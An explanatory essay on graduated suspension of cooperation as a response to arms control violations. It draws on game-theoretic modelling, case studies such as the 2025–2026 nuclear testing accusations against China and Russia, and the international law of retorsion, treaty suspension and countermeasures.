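# Graduated suspension of cooperation as a response to arms control violations

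## What suspending cooperation means

When a state breaks an arms control agreement, or tests a weapon that most others consider off limits, one response short of war is to suspend cooperation with it for a time. The states that object might withhold aid, close a joint research programme, cancel military staff talks, or stop sending the data that a treaty requires. In a graduated suspension, they take increasingly serious steps, each of which leaves the offender room to comply, and they resume cooperation once it meets a stated condition.

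Fred Charles Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the standard statement of the problem behind such responses in *After Detection – What?* (1961). Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the argument concerned whether anyone could detect a secret test. Iklé asked what the injured side would do after detecting a violation. He argued that a government thinking of cheating considers what will follow detection, and that if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even near-certain detection will not deter it.

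In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND research memorandum, Ikle (1960) sorted the consequences of a detected violation into the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He expected little of world opinion, because people soon forget. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé also argued that political and economic sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured government would soon have more important business with the violator. Merely restoring the military balance would not deter much either, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught. Iklé put more faith in the prospect of a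 punitive military build-up, although it would cost the injured side money and raise the risk of an arms race.

On this account, suspending cooperation is a weak tool unless military measures back it up. But Iklé was writing about two hostile blocs and, almost exclusively, one proposed treaty. By 2001, Roberts notes, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular firms. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, apart from those where the violating regime itself had changed.

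A later study, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), had similar results. It examined German violations of the Versailles Treaty, an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar dispute ended in peaceful compliance. That record is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about suspension in particular, because the study covered only violations that had dragged on for years, and the responses were mostly inspections, sanctions and military threats.

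### Treaties and norms

Iklé wrote about violations of agreements, but some acts that lead states to suspend cooperation break no treaty in force. The difference affects which responses are lawful and how sure anyone can be that there was a breach.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, was a treaty in the full sense. Both sides had consented to it, and it provided for a commission to take up questions of compliance. According to the Harvard project Russia Matters, the US State Department found Russia "in violation of its obligations" under the treaty in each annual report from 2014 to 2017 because of a new cruise missile. Whether or not one accepted the finding, it was clearly a claim that Russia had broken a treaty obligation.

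Nuclear testing is a more awkward case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. According to Newsday, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have only signed it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it; and Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, the restraints on the nuclear-armed states are mostly moratoria, promises that each government made and can withdraw on its own. The United States has observed one since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). These promises are an example of a norm, a shared expectation about conduct that is not legally binding. States have nevertheless kept this one rather well. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium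 Passes a Milestone*, North Korea carried out the most recent test, in September 2017, and every other nuclear-armed state made its last between 1990 and 1998.

The distinction between norm and treaty is slightly blurred. The Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington advocacy group, points out that a state that has signed the test ban must respect its central purpose even before the treaty enters into force. So a Chinese or American test would raise a legal question that an Indian one would not, because India has not signed.

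A dispute over nuclear testing that ran from 2025 through 2026 shows what follows from relying on a norm rather than a treaty in force. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that Russia and China had been conducting nuclear tests in violation of their moratoria, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. Both countries deny testing, as Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Nobody can send inspectors to check until the test ban treaty enters into force. Until then, the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* warns, forbidden experiments at the old test sites might escape notice, and observers might mistake other activity for a test. The governments also may not mean the same thing by a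 moratorium. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* urges the United States, Russia and China to start expert talks on how each understands its commitment.

A state that wants to respond to a breach of a norm must first argue that the norm existed. Treaties reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. For instance, the ban on biological weapons permits defensive research, and Roberts calls the line between that and forbidden work murky.

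### What states can suspend

A state can suspend only what it already provides or shares, so the available measures depend on how much the two sides were doing together beforehand. The usual candidates are:

- Development aid, export credits and loans, including loans from international banks in which the injured state has a vote.
- Military contacts such as joint exercises, port visits, staff talks and places at officer schools.
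- Scientific exchange, from visits by individual researchers to shared experiments and access to laboratories.
- The supply of technology, for example reactor fuel, aircraft parts or advanced computers.
- The exchange of data under an arms control agreement, such as notices of missile launches or lists of where weapons are.
- A seat or a vote in an international organisation, which a member can lose for a time while remaining a member.

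Some forms of cooperation are easier to restore than others. If a bank pays out a loan a year late, the borrower loses time and interest but still gets the loan. Withheld data is harder to make up for. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, remarks that a duty to give notice of an activity has no value after the activity has taken place. A state that stops its notifications can resume them later, but the ones it missed will be of no use to the other side.

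Koch and colleagues asked which responses governments had considered in each case. Their checklist runs from inaction and accommodation through diplomatic pressure, a retaliatory breach of another arms control limit, and economic sanctions to military action. It has no separate entry for suspending cooperation, which belongs somewhere in the middle. A protest only embarrasses the target, whereas a suspension takes away something it was getting. An embargo goes further because it forbids trade in general or in whole classes of goods, including trade by private firms that had no part in any official cooperation. Termination ends the arrangement permanently, and military force is a different kind of response.

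In practice, suspension can overlap with other responses. Enough separate suspensions add up to an embargo, and a suspension that never ends is hard to tell from termination. When the suspended duty is a limit on weapons, the injured state is free to build them, which brings the measure close to the military responses that Iklé thought more likely to deter.

### Retorsion, countermeasure, suspension and termination

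In international law, retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act. A state needs no prior breach to justify it, because it breaks no obligation by doing it. The International Law Commission gives the example of withdrawing a voluntary aid programme. A donor that never promised the money may stop sending it, even if the recipient has done nothing illegal.

Chatham House (2024), the London policy institute, describes countermeasures as otherwise unlawful measures, such as breaches of treaty obligations, that a state may take under strict conditions to address another state's prior breach of international law. Lawyers usually cite an aviation dispute of the 1970s as an example. France refused to let American carriers switch aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by ordering Air France to suspend its flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found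 that France had broken the two countries' air services agreement and that the American response was proportionate.

Suspension is a temporary halt to cooperation or to a treaty duty, meant to end when the other side meets a condition. Article 72 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets out the formal version for treaties. During a suspension, the parties need not perform the treaty towards each other, but their legal relations otherwise stay the same, and they must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019.

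Termination is permanent. Under Article 70, it releases the parties from further performance but does not undo rights they acquired while the treaty was in force. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the American withdrawal took effect, and only a new agreement could bring its limits back.

Suspension and termination describe what happens to the cooperation, while retorsion and countermeasure describe the legal standing of the act, so the four terms are not steps on a single scale. Suspending voluntary aid, for example, is a retorsion, while suspending flights that a treaty guarantees is a countermeasure. Formally suspending a treaty after a material breach (roughly, a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose) differs from a countermeasure because it temporarily lifts the duty itself. In a countermeasure, the duty remains, and the other party's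 earlier breach excuses the failure to perform it.

Officials often use the word "countermeasures" loosely. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in November 2026 that Russia would have to take adequate and proportionate "countermeasures" if the United States or any other state tested a nuclear weapon. He could have meant a Russian test, a diplomatic step, or anything in between.

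### The choices in every case

Ulyanov's warning specified a trigger but left almost everything else open. A government designing a suspension has to decide what triggers it, what it stops, what it leaves in place, and what the other side must do to end it.

Somebody has to judge that the trigger for suspension has occurred, whether it is an explosion, a refused inspection or a missed deadline. Iklé thought that the evidence must seem authoritative and impartial to the public. Roberts writes that the United States has often struggled to meet that standard even with its friends. He attributes much of this difficulty to the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Partners may also accept the evidence but not care about the violation. Roberts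 observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's.

A state often cannot answer a violation in kind, as it would by withholding data from a state that withheld data, because it has nothing of the same kind to withhold. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and, as Roberts says, was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia's violation of the ban. A state that has already carried out its half of a bargain is in a similar position. The International Law Commission therefore does not require countermeasures to match the obligation that the other side broke, though it considers them easier to justify when they involve a closely related obligation. States responding to a weapons test usually have to suspend something unrelated to testing, such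 as loans or military visits.

The cooperation that states preserve during a suspension deserves more attention than it gets. Some cooperation, above all diplomatic contact, is more valuable during a dispute than before it. The Commission says countermeasures may not breach the inviolability of diplomats, both for this reason and because envoys would otherwise become "resident hostages" to every dispute. Technical cooperation can also continue. Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023 but stayed in the treaty's monitoring network, which is to have 337 facilities worldwide, including 32 on Russian territory. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said in Chernenko's interview for the newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that Russia keeps its stations working and sends their data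 to Vienna. Other governments can therefore still watch for a Russian nuclear test.

The restoration condition separates a suspension from a punishment. If the breach is ongoing, the condition is fairly obvious. The United States, for example, demanded for more than six years that the Krasnoyarsk radar be dismantled. Setting a condition is harder after a weapons test, which cannot be undone. The condition must then concern future conduct, such as a public promise to stop testing, a signature on a treaty, or access for inspectors, and the injured states have to agree on how much of this is enough. If the condition is vague, the target cannot know what it would gain by complying, and if the target will never meet it, the suspension is in effect a termination.

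Agreements on artificial intelligence would require the same four decisions. A compute agreement limits or monitors the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. A testing agreement sets up evaluations of AI models, often by an outside body, before or after release. In late 2026, binding agreements of either kind between states were still proposals.

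## Why respond in steps: deterrence, error and escalation

If would-be cheaters weigh gains against consequences, as Iklé assumed, a heavier threat deters more, so deterrence alone seems to favor threatening to end cooperation completely and permanently. But injured states also have reason to choose responses they can undo, because accusations are sometimes mistaken, and to start with mild ones, because governments sometimes break agreements unintentionally.

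### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose that two states have an arms control agreement and some related cooperation. Each year, both states receive a payoff of 3 if both comply. If only one cheats, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. While they suspend cooperation, each receives 1. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in the computer tournaments he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

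If the states met only once, both would cheat. When they meet repeatedly, a state that cheats risks losing future cooperation. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period counts as 2.7 today. A low d might describe a leader who is impatient or who doubts that the agreement will last.

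Now suppose that the injured state answers any violation by suspending cooperation for T periods and then resumes it. The cheater gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once. In each of the next T periods it receives 1 instead of 3. The threat deters if

5 − 3 ≤ (3 − 1)(d + d² + … + d^T),

which simplifies to d + d² + … + d^T ≥ 1. The lowest d at which the threat works depends on the length of the suspension:

| Length of suspension | Condition | Lowest d that deters |
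|---|---|---|
| One period | d ≥ 1 | None below 1 |
| Two periods | d + d² ≥ 1 | 0.618 |
| Three periods | d + d² + d³ ≥ 1 | 0.544 |
| Permanent | d/(1 − d) ≥ 1 | 0.5 |

A one-period suspension never deters cheating, because the cheater gains now and discounts the equal loss that comes later. Two periods are enough to deter a fairly patient state. Making the suspension permanent adds rather little, since the only additional states it deters are those with d between 0.5 and 0.618.

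These threats are credible in that neither state gains by cooperating alone during a suspension, since it would receive 0 instead of 1. But halfway through a suspension, both states would be better off if they resumed cooperation early. This makes the threats less credible, because a violator that expects an early resumption has less to fear. Iklé raised a version of the same problem when he worried that the injured government would soon have more important business with the violator.

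### What mistakes cost

So far, nobody has made a mistake. Suppose instead that in each period of honest cooperation there is a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, and suspends. Let V be the value of cooperation to each state, counting all later periods at their discounted weight, and let d be 0.9. Without errors, V is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With errors and two-period suspensions,

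V = 3 + 0.9[0.95V + 0.05(1 + 0.9 + 0.81V)].

The inner bracket is the value of two periods of suspension followed by a return to cooperation. Solving gives V = 3.0855/0.10855, or about 28.4. If the suspension is permanent, the inner bracket equals 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and V falls to 3.45/0.145, or about 23.8. Mistakes therefore reduce the value of cooperation to each state by about 5% under the short suspension and about 21% under the permanent one. Under the permanent rule, two states that never cheat will on average lose their agreement after 20 periods.

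The shorter suspension still deters, because a state that cheats once and is certain to face a suspension can expect about 27.4, against 28.4 if it complies. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Edward Green and Robert Porter, 1984) finds a similar result for cartels. It models firms that cannot observe each other's output and so cannot tell secret cheating from a fall in demand. The firms respond to low prices with price wars of limited length, even though none of them has cheated, because they would all cheat if low prices brought no response.

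Missed violations, by contrast, are a reason to threaten longer suspensions. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, two-period suspensions deter only if at least about 68% of violations lead to suspension, while a permanent suspension deters if about 21% do. Even when detection is poor, as it might also be under an agreement on AI, the injured side need not threaten a permanent suspension. If only 30% of violations lead to suspension, eight periods are enough to deter, and cooperation is still worth about 25.9, compared with 23.8 under the permanent rule.

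A suspension of fixed length is reversible, but it doesn't become more severe with repeated violations. A graduated response might suspend cooperation for one period after the first violation and end it permanently after the second. Without false alarms, this rule gives a state with a d of 0.9 a reason to cheat once. If it then complies, it receives 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2, slightly more than the 30 it would get from complying throughout. False alarms remove this incentive. After a first violation, a single false alarm could end cooperation permanently, so the severe second penalty helps deter even the first violation. In this example, cooperation is then worth about 27.6, while a first violation brings only about 25.2.

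The payoffs are invented, so the totals illustrate the reasoning and don't describe any actual pair of states. The model also assumes that the two states are equals, that each suspension is all or nothing, and that both sides agree on when it starts and ends. The violator's gain lasts for one period in the model, although a state that tests a weapon keeps what it learns. False alarms are also assumed to be random, but a real accuser may want a pretext.

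### The disputes over very small nuclear tests

Accusations about very small nuclear tests show how uncertain the facts can be. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions but doesn't define the term. The United States has long read it as a "zero-yield" ban. Under that reading, a state may compress plutonium with chemical explosives as long as the experiment is subcritical, meaning that it produces no self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty forbids supercritical experiments, which do produce one, however little energy they release.

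Sources disagree somewhat about how firm this line is. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball 2019) cites public statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to show that all five accept it. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) in effect treats it as more a political distinction than a technical one, because it is hard to define the point at which spontaneous fission becomes a self-sustaining reaction.

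In May 2019 Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Asked whether Russia was actually conducting tests with a nuclear yield, he would say only that it had the capability. Two weeks later his agency went further and said the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted such tests, but it did not give its level of confidence. Russia denied the charge. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and campaigns for the treaty, points out that a senior State Department official had told Congress in December 2015 that only North Korea had carried out such tests in this century. The U.S. State Department (2025) recalled its earlier finding about Russia in its compliance report of April 2025, but identified no new issues with any country's moratorium. It attributed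 its continuing concern about Russia and China partly to their lack of transparency.

Ten months later the United States made a much more specific accusation. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted one test on 22 June 2020 (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal.

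Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Six days later he called it a "probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's ambassador called the accusation a pretext for American testing.

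Outside experts could neither confirm nor rule out the alleged test. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, told NPR that the ratio of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and a tunnel test might leave no visible trace.

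The CTBTO's own account also changed. In October 2025 its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the monitoring network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd, 2025). On the day of DiNanno's speech, he said that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question (Floyd, 2026). Eleven days later he reported that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from those data alone (Floyd, 2026).

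Even the feasibility of decoupling, the alleged method, is uncertain. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies which found that decoupling had reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt, but would reduce it by a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Liang writes that China conducted its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, whereas Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable because it lies in a salt lake.

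The American charge may still be correct. US agencies have unpublished sources, and United24 Media, relaying the Washington Post, reported in March 2026 that the agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests. But other governments have to decide based on the evidence available to them. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), noted in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. False alarms also happen. According to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, Floyd has had to rebut persistent social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

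### Why doubt favours steps that can be undone

In the model, each side loses 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 from a wrongful two-period suspension and 20 from a wrongful permanent one. An accuser that isn't sure of its facts should consider that difference, and also what it may learn later. The United States made its detailed accusation more than five years after the event, and Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts to interpret the old data. In October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) reported another such experiment. A government can tighten or lift a suspension as the evidence improves, but it can't undo a nuclear test.

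The Trump administration has nevertheless threatened to respond by testing. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Yeaw made clear in February 2026 that this could mean low-yield explosions, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that an American test would probably lead other countries to test in turn. If the original accusation was mistaken, countries would then have abandoned the moratorium because of an earthquake. Even if it was correct, the United States might still lose from a return to testing. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the country has data from 1,054 past tests and the best computer models, so its rivals have more to learn from new tests than it does.

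Withdrawing the American signature from the treaty, another drastic option, would make it harder for the United States, the accuser, to detect violations. Kimball notes that only signatories receive the monitoring network's data. The first Trump administration told Congress that losing monitoring capability could deprive the country of irreplaceable information.

The harm a violator can do while the injured states gather evidence depends on the size of its tests. According to the National Academies study that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state pursue better implosion designs. An experiment just above the critical threshold is much less useful. Waiting a year to see whether a rival will admit visitors is therefore a small risk if the suspected tests are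 tiny, but a larger one if they have yields of hundreds of tons, as DiNanno alleged of the tests China was preparing.

Doubt also affects what the injured states should demand. They could hardly require China to admit to a test it denies, and no inspection in 2026 is likely to prove what happened in a tunnel in 2020, so future access is the more realistic demand. In 2019 Kimball proposed that technical experts visit the Russian and American sites, and Rodgers and Bermudez propose similar exchanges that would include Lop Nur. In late 2026, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reported quiet talks between the American and Chinese governments, and *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for reciprocal visits. According to Yeaw, China had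 earlier refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site.

A state has reason not to suspend cooperation on every suspicion. Even a short suspension does some harm, and if accusations are frequent and weak, the target may conclude that it gains nothing by complying. In the model, deterrence depends on how much more likely suspension is after cheating than after complying. Better inspection increases that difference, but a greater readiness to accuse may not. The treaty organisation can't yet carry out real on-site inspections, but it has been rehearsing them, most recently in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, as Chernenko reported.

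### Why the first step might be mild

The argument from error supports reversible responses but doesn't by itself support small ones, since a two-period suspension in the model stops cooperation completely. The case for starting mildly comes mostly from studies of other kinds of rule-breaking.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how villagers manage pastures, forests and irrigation water that they hold in common. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed the features of arrangements that had lasted for generations in places such as the Swiss Alps, Japan and Spain. One was graduated sanctions. A first offender usually received a small penalty, and penalties rose with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. Ostrom thought that a small penalty showed the offender that someone had noticed and reassured everyone else, most of whom were willing to comply as long as others did.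 A heavy fine on a farmer who had taken water in an emergency might only make him resentful. Her evidence is a pattern across cases and doesn't prove that graduated sanctions made the arrangements last. It is also much easier for villagers to watch their neighbours' fields than for states to monitor a tunnel in Xinjiang.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite reached a similar conclusion about business regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base and, if that fails, moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the firm's licence. They reasoned that a regulator seldom knows in advance whether a firm wants to comply or is weighing whether it can get away with a violation. Punishing the first kind of firm destroys its goodwill, and relying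 on persuasion alone lets the second kind exploit the regulator. The regulator finds out which kind it faces by starting low and escalating only when the firm fails to respond. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only one drastic penalty is in a weak position, because firms know it will rarely dare to use it. A government whose only possible response to a violation is to leave the treaty has the same problem.

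The comparison with states is limited because a regulator has legal authority over a firm and can close it, but no state has that power over another nuclear power. The severe penalty at the top of the pyramid may therefore be missing, and in the model the mild first step worked only because a severe second step followed.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, lawyers who had both served in the US government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states generally intend to keep their agreements and that most failures are not deliberate. Treaty language is ambiguous, some governments lack the money or control to do what they promised, and circumstances change after a treaty is signed. The Chayeses concluded that other parties should mostly respond by asking for information, settling disputes over meaning and helping governments build the capacity to comply.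 They considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and usually ineffective.

The testing disputes fit this account in some respects. The treaty leaves its central term undefined, and a nuclear yield can be accidental. Rodgers and Bermudez mention an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons, and think that something similar, on a smaller scale, could have happened in China. If so, the right first response would be to ask for an explanation. But DiNanno alleged deliberate concealment, and a state that digs a cavern to muffle an explosion is not acting on a misreading of the treaty.

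George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states comply with most treaties most of the time, but argued that this is because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. A high rate of compliance with shallow agreements is little evidence of how states would behave under deep ones, which require real sacrifice and so create a temptation to cheat. Deeper agreements need heavier punishment to support them. In the model, raising the payoff from cheating from 5 to 7 doubles the immediate gain from 2 to 4. With a d of 0.9, a two-period suspension then no longer deters cheating, and the injured state must suspend cooperation for at least three periods.

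This reply is persuasive about deterrence, and it applies to the testing moratorium. If Rodgers and Bermudez are right about American data and computers, the United States gave up relatively little by not testing, so its restraint is poor evidence that gentle responses would hold back a state with more to gain. But Downs and his co-authors showed only that deep agreements need strong enforcement available, not that injured states should use all of it at the first sign of trouble, when they may not yet know whether they are dealing with an error, an accident or a plan.

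### Whether small steps give the target time to adapt

Critics of gradual pressure object that it gives the target time to find other lenders or suppliers and build up stocks before the serious measures arrive. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues drew that lesson from the sanctions cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, and advised governments that impose sanctions to do so quickly and at full strength.

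The model can represent this objection. Suppose that the target needs two periods to replace what it has lost. If the injured state suspends all cooperation at once, the target receives 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and then 3 again. With a d of 0.9, its discounted loss is 1.8 + 0.81 = 2.61, which exceeds the gain of 2 from cheating, so the threat deters. If the injured state instead suspends half of the cooperation first and the rest a period later, the target loses 1 in the first period and uses that time to prepare. It then loses only 1 in the second period, when the suspension is complete, and nothing after that. Its discounted loss is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is less than the gain from cheating, so the threat fails to deter. The objection is correct whenever the target can adapt faster than the other side escalates.

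The historical cases Koch and colleagues examined give it some support. Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 and, to a lesser extent, North Korea made partial concessions when caught. The Weimar government also exploited disagreements between Britain and France, and Koch and colleagues write that by 1927 both countries were tired of enforcing the Versailles Treaty. Delay favoured the violator, which cared more about the violation than the other parties cared about compliance. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States outlasted the Soviet Union, although Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Gorbachev had not come to power.

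Sudden force did not reliably work better. Koch and colleagues found that the threat of military action was perhaps the most effective inducement in the hardest cases, but they judged that the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, in response to Iraq's obstruction of inspections, was counterproductive.

The danger of adaptation is greatest for goods that the target can buy elsewhere, and smaller for things that only the injured state can supply, such as access to its laboratories or data from its own forces. The danger also depends on how long each step lasts. A government can take a mild first step and still move to a severe one within weeks if it has prepared both. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and decide on their responses in advance, and this preparation therefore matters more for a graduated response than for one imposed all at once.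 They add that a government may be reluctant to let others know that it is planning for cheating, although letting them know would help to deter it.

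## When suspension is lawful

A government that plans its responses to a violation in advance must also work out which are lawful. Retorsion, suspension for material breach and countermeasures each have their own conditions, and a state that misjudges those conditions may itself be in breach.

In 2023, Russia and the United States stopped carrying out much of New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. Russia said it was suspending the treaty, while the United States said the treaty was still in force and described its own steps as countermeasures.

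### Retorsion

The International Law Commission's examples of retorsion include the withdrawal of voluntary aid, limits on diplomatic contacts, and various kinds of embargo. The Commission considers the motive irrelevant as long as the act breaks no duty owed to the target. For example, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration paused long-running official talks on strategic stability, according to Bugos's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (2023). No treaty required the talks, so the United States needed no legal justification for pausing them.

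Retorsion is often the only legally safe response when a state has broken a norm but not a legal obligation. A country that tests a nuclear weapon without having accepted any ban has breached no duty, so other states have no wrongful act to answer with a countermeasure. They can still stop voluntary help, but they have to check that they are not legally bound to provide it. A donor may have signed a contract to pay out a loan, or a trade agreement may rule out an embargo. In either case, the state needs another legal ground to act.

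### Suspending a treaty after a material breach

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows states to suspend or terminate a treaty that another party has materially breached. What they may do depends on how many parties the treaty has:

| Type of treaty | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The other party | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
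| Multilateral | All the other parties, if unanimous | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it, either towards the violator or among all parties |
| Multilateral | A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the violator |
| Multilateral | Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend all or part of the treaty with respect to itself |

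The last rule suits arms control because a state can hardly disarm towards some members of a treaty while rearming towards another. If one member of a disarmament treaty secretly builds an arsenal, each of the others may therefore suspend its own obligations towards all members. But no single party can terminate a multilateral treaty because of a breach.

A state commits a material breach only if it repudiates the treaty or violates an essential provision. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough.

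Article 60 covers only the treaty that the violator breached. If the test ban treaty were in force and one party tested a weapon, the article might free the others to test, but it would not entitle them to stop performing an unrelated aid agreement. They would have to justify stopping it as a lawful countermeasure.

Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If another party objects, the parties must look for a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After 12 months without a solution, any party to the dispute can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not give notice can still raise its grounds later, in answer to a complaint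 that it isn't performing the treaty.

The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it, so these articles don't bind it as treaty law. But the International Court of Justice has treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law, which binds all states. The exact timetable in Article 65 is less likely to be customary law than the general duty to give notice and reasons in good faith.

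### Countermeasures

Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contain the rules on countermeasures. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). Although the articles are not a treaty, courts and arbitrators often rely on them as evidence of customary law.

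A countermeasure must respond to an actual breach, and an honest belief that one occurred is not enough. The Commission warns that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the United States stopped performing a treaty with China because of the alleged 2020 test, and the seismic event turned out to be an earthquake, the United States would itself be in breach. Retorsion carries no such risk, which is another reason to prefer it while the evidence is uncertain.

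The purpose must be to induce the other state to comply, not to punish it. Compliance means stopping the breach, if it continues, and making reparation. Tribunals examine the purpose. *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the Commission's commentary and later case law, describes a 2007 award in a dispute over a Mexican tax on soft drinks. Mexico defended the tax as a response to American breaches of a trade agreement. The arbitrators rejected this defence because they found that Mexico had not introduced the tax to induce American compliance.

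This requirement can be hard to apply after a weapons test, which may leave no continuing breach to stop. The Commission allows countermeasures to obtain reparation for a finished act, since otherwise a state could escape them by finishing quickly. But it doubts that a state which has stopped and paid compensation should face countermeasures merely for refusing symbolic amends. It thinks similar considerations apply to assurances that the state won't repeat the act, which are usually what other governments want most after a test.

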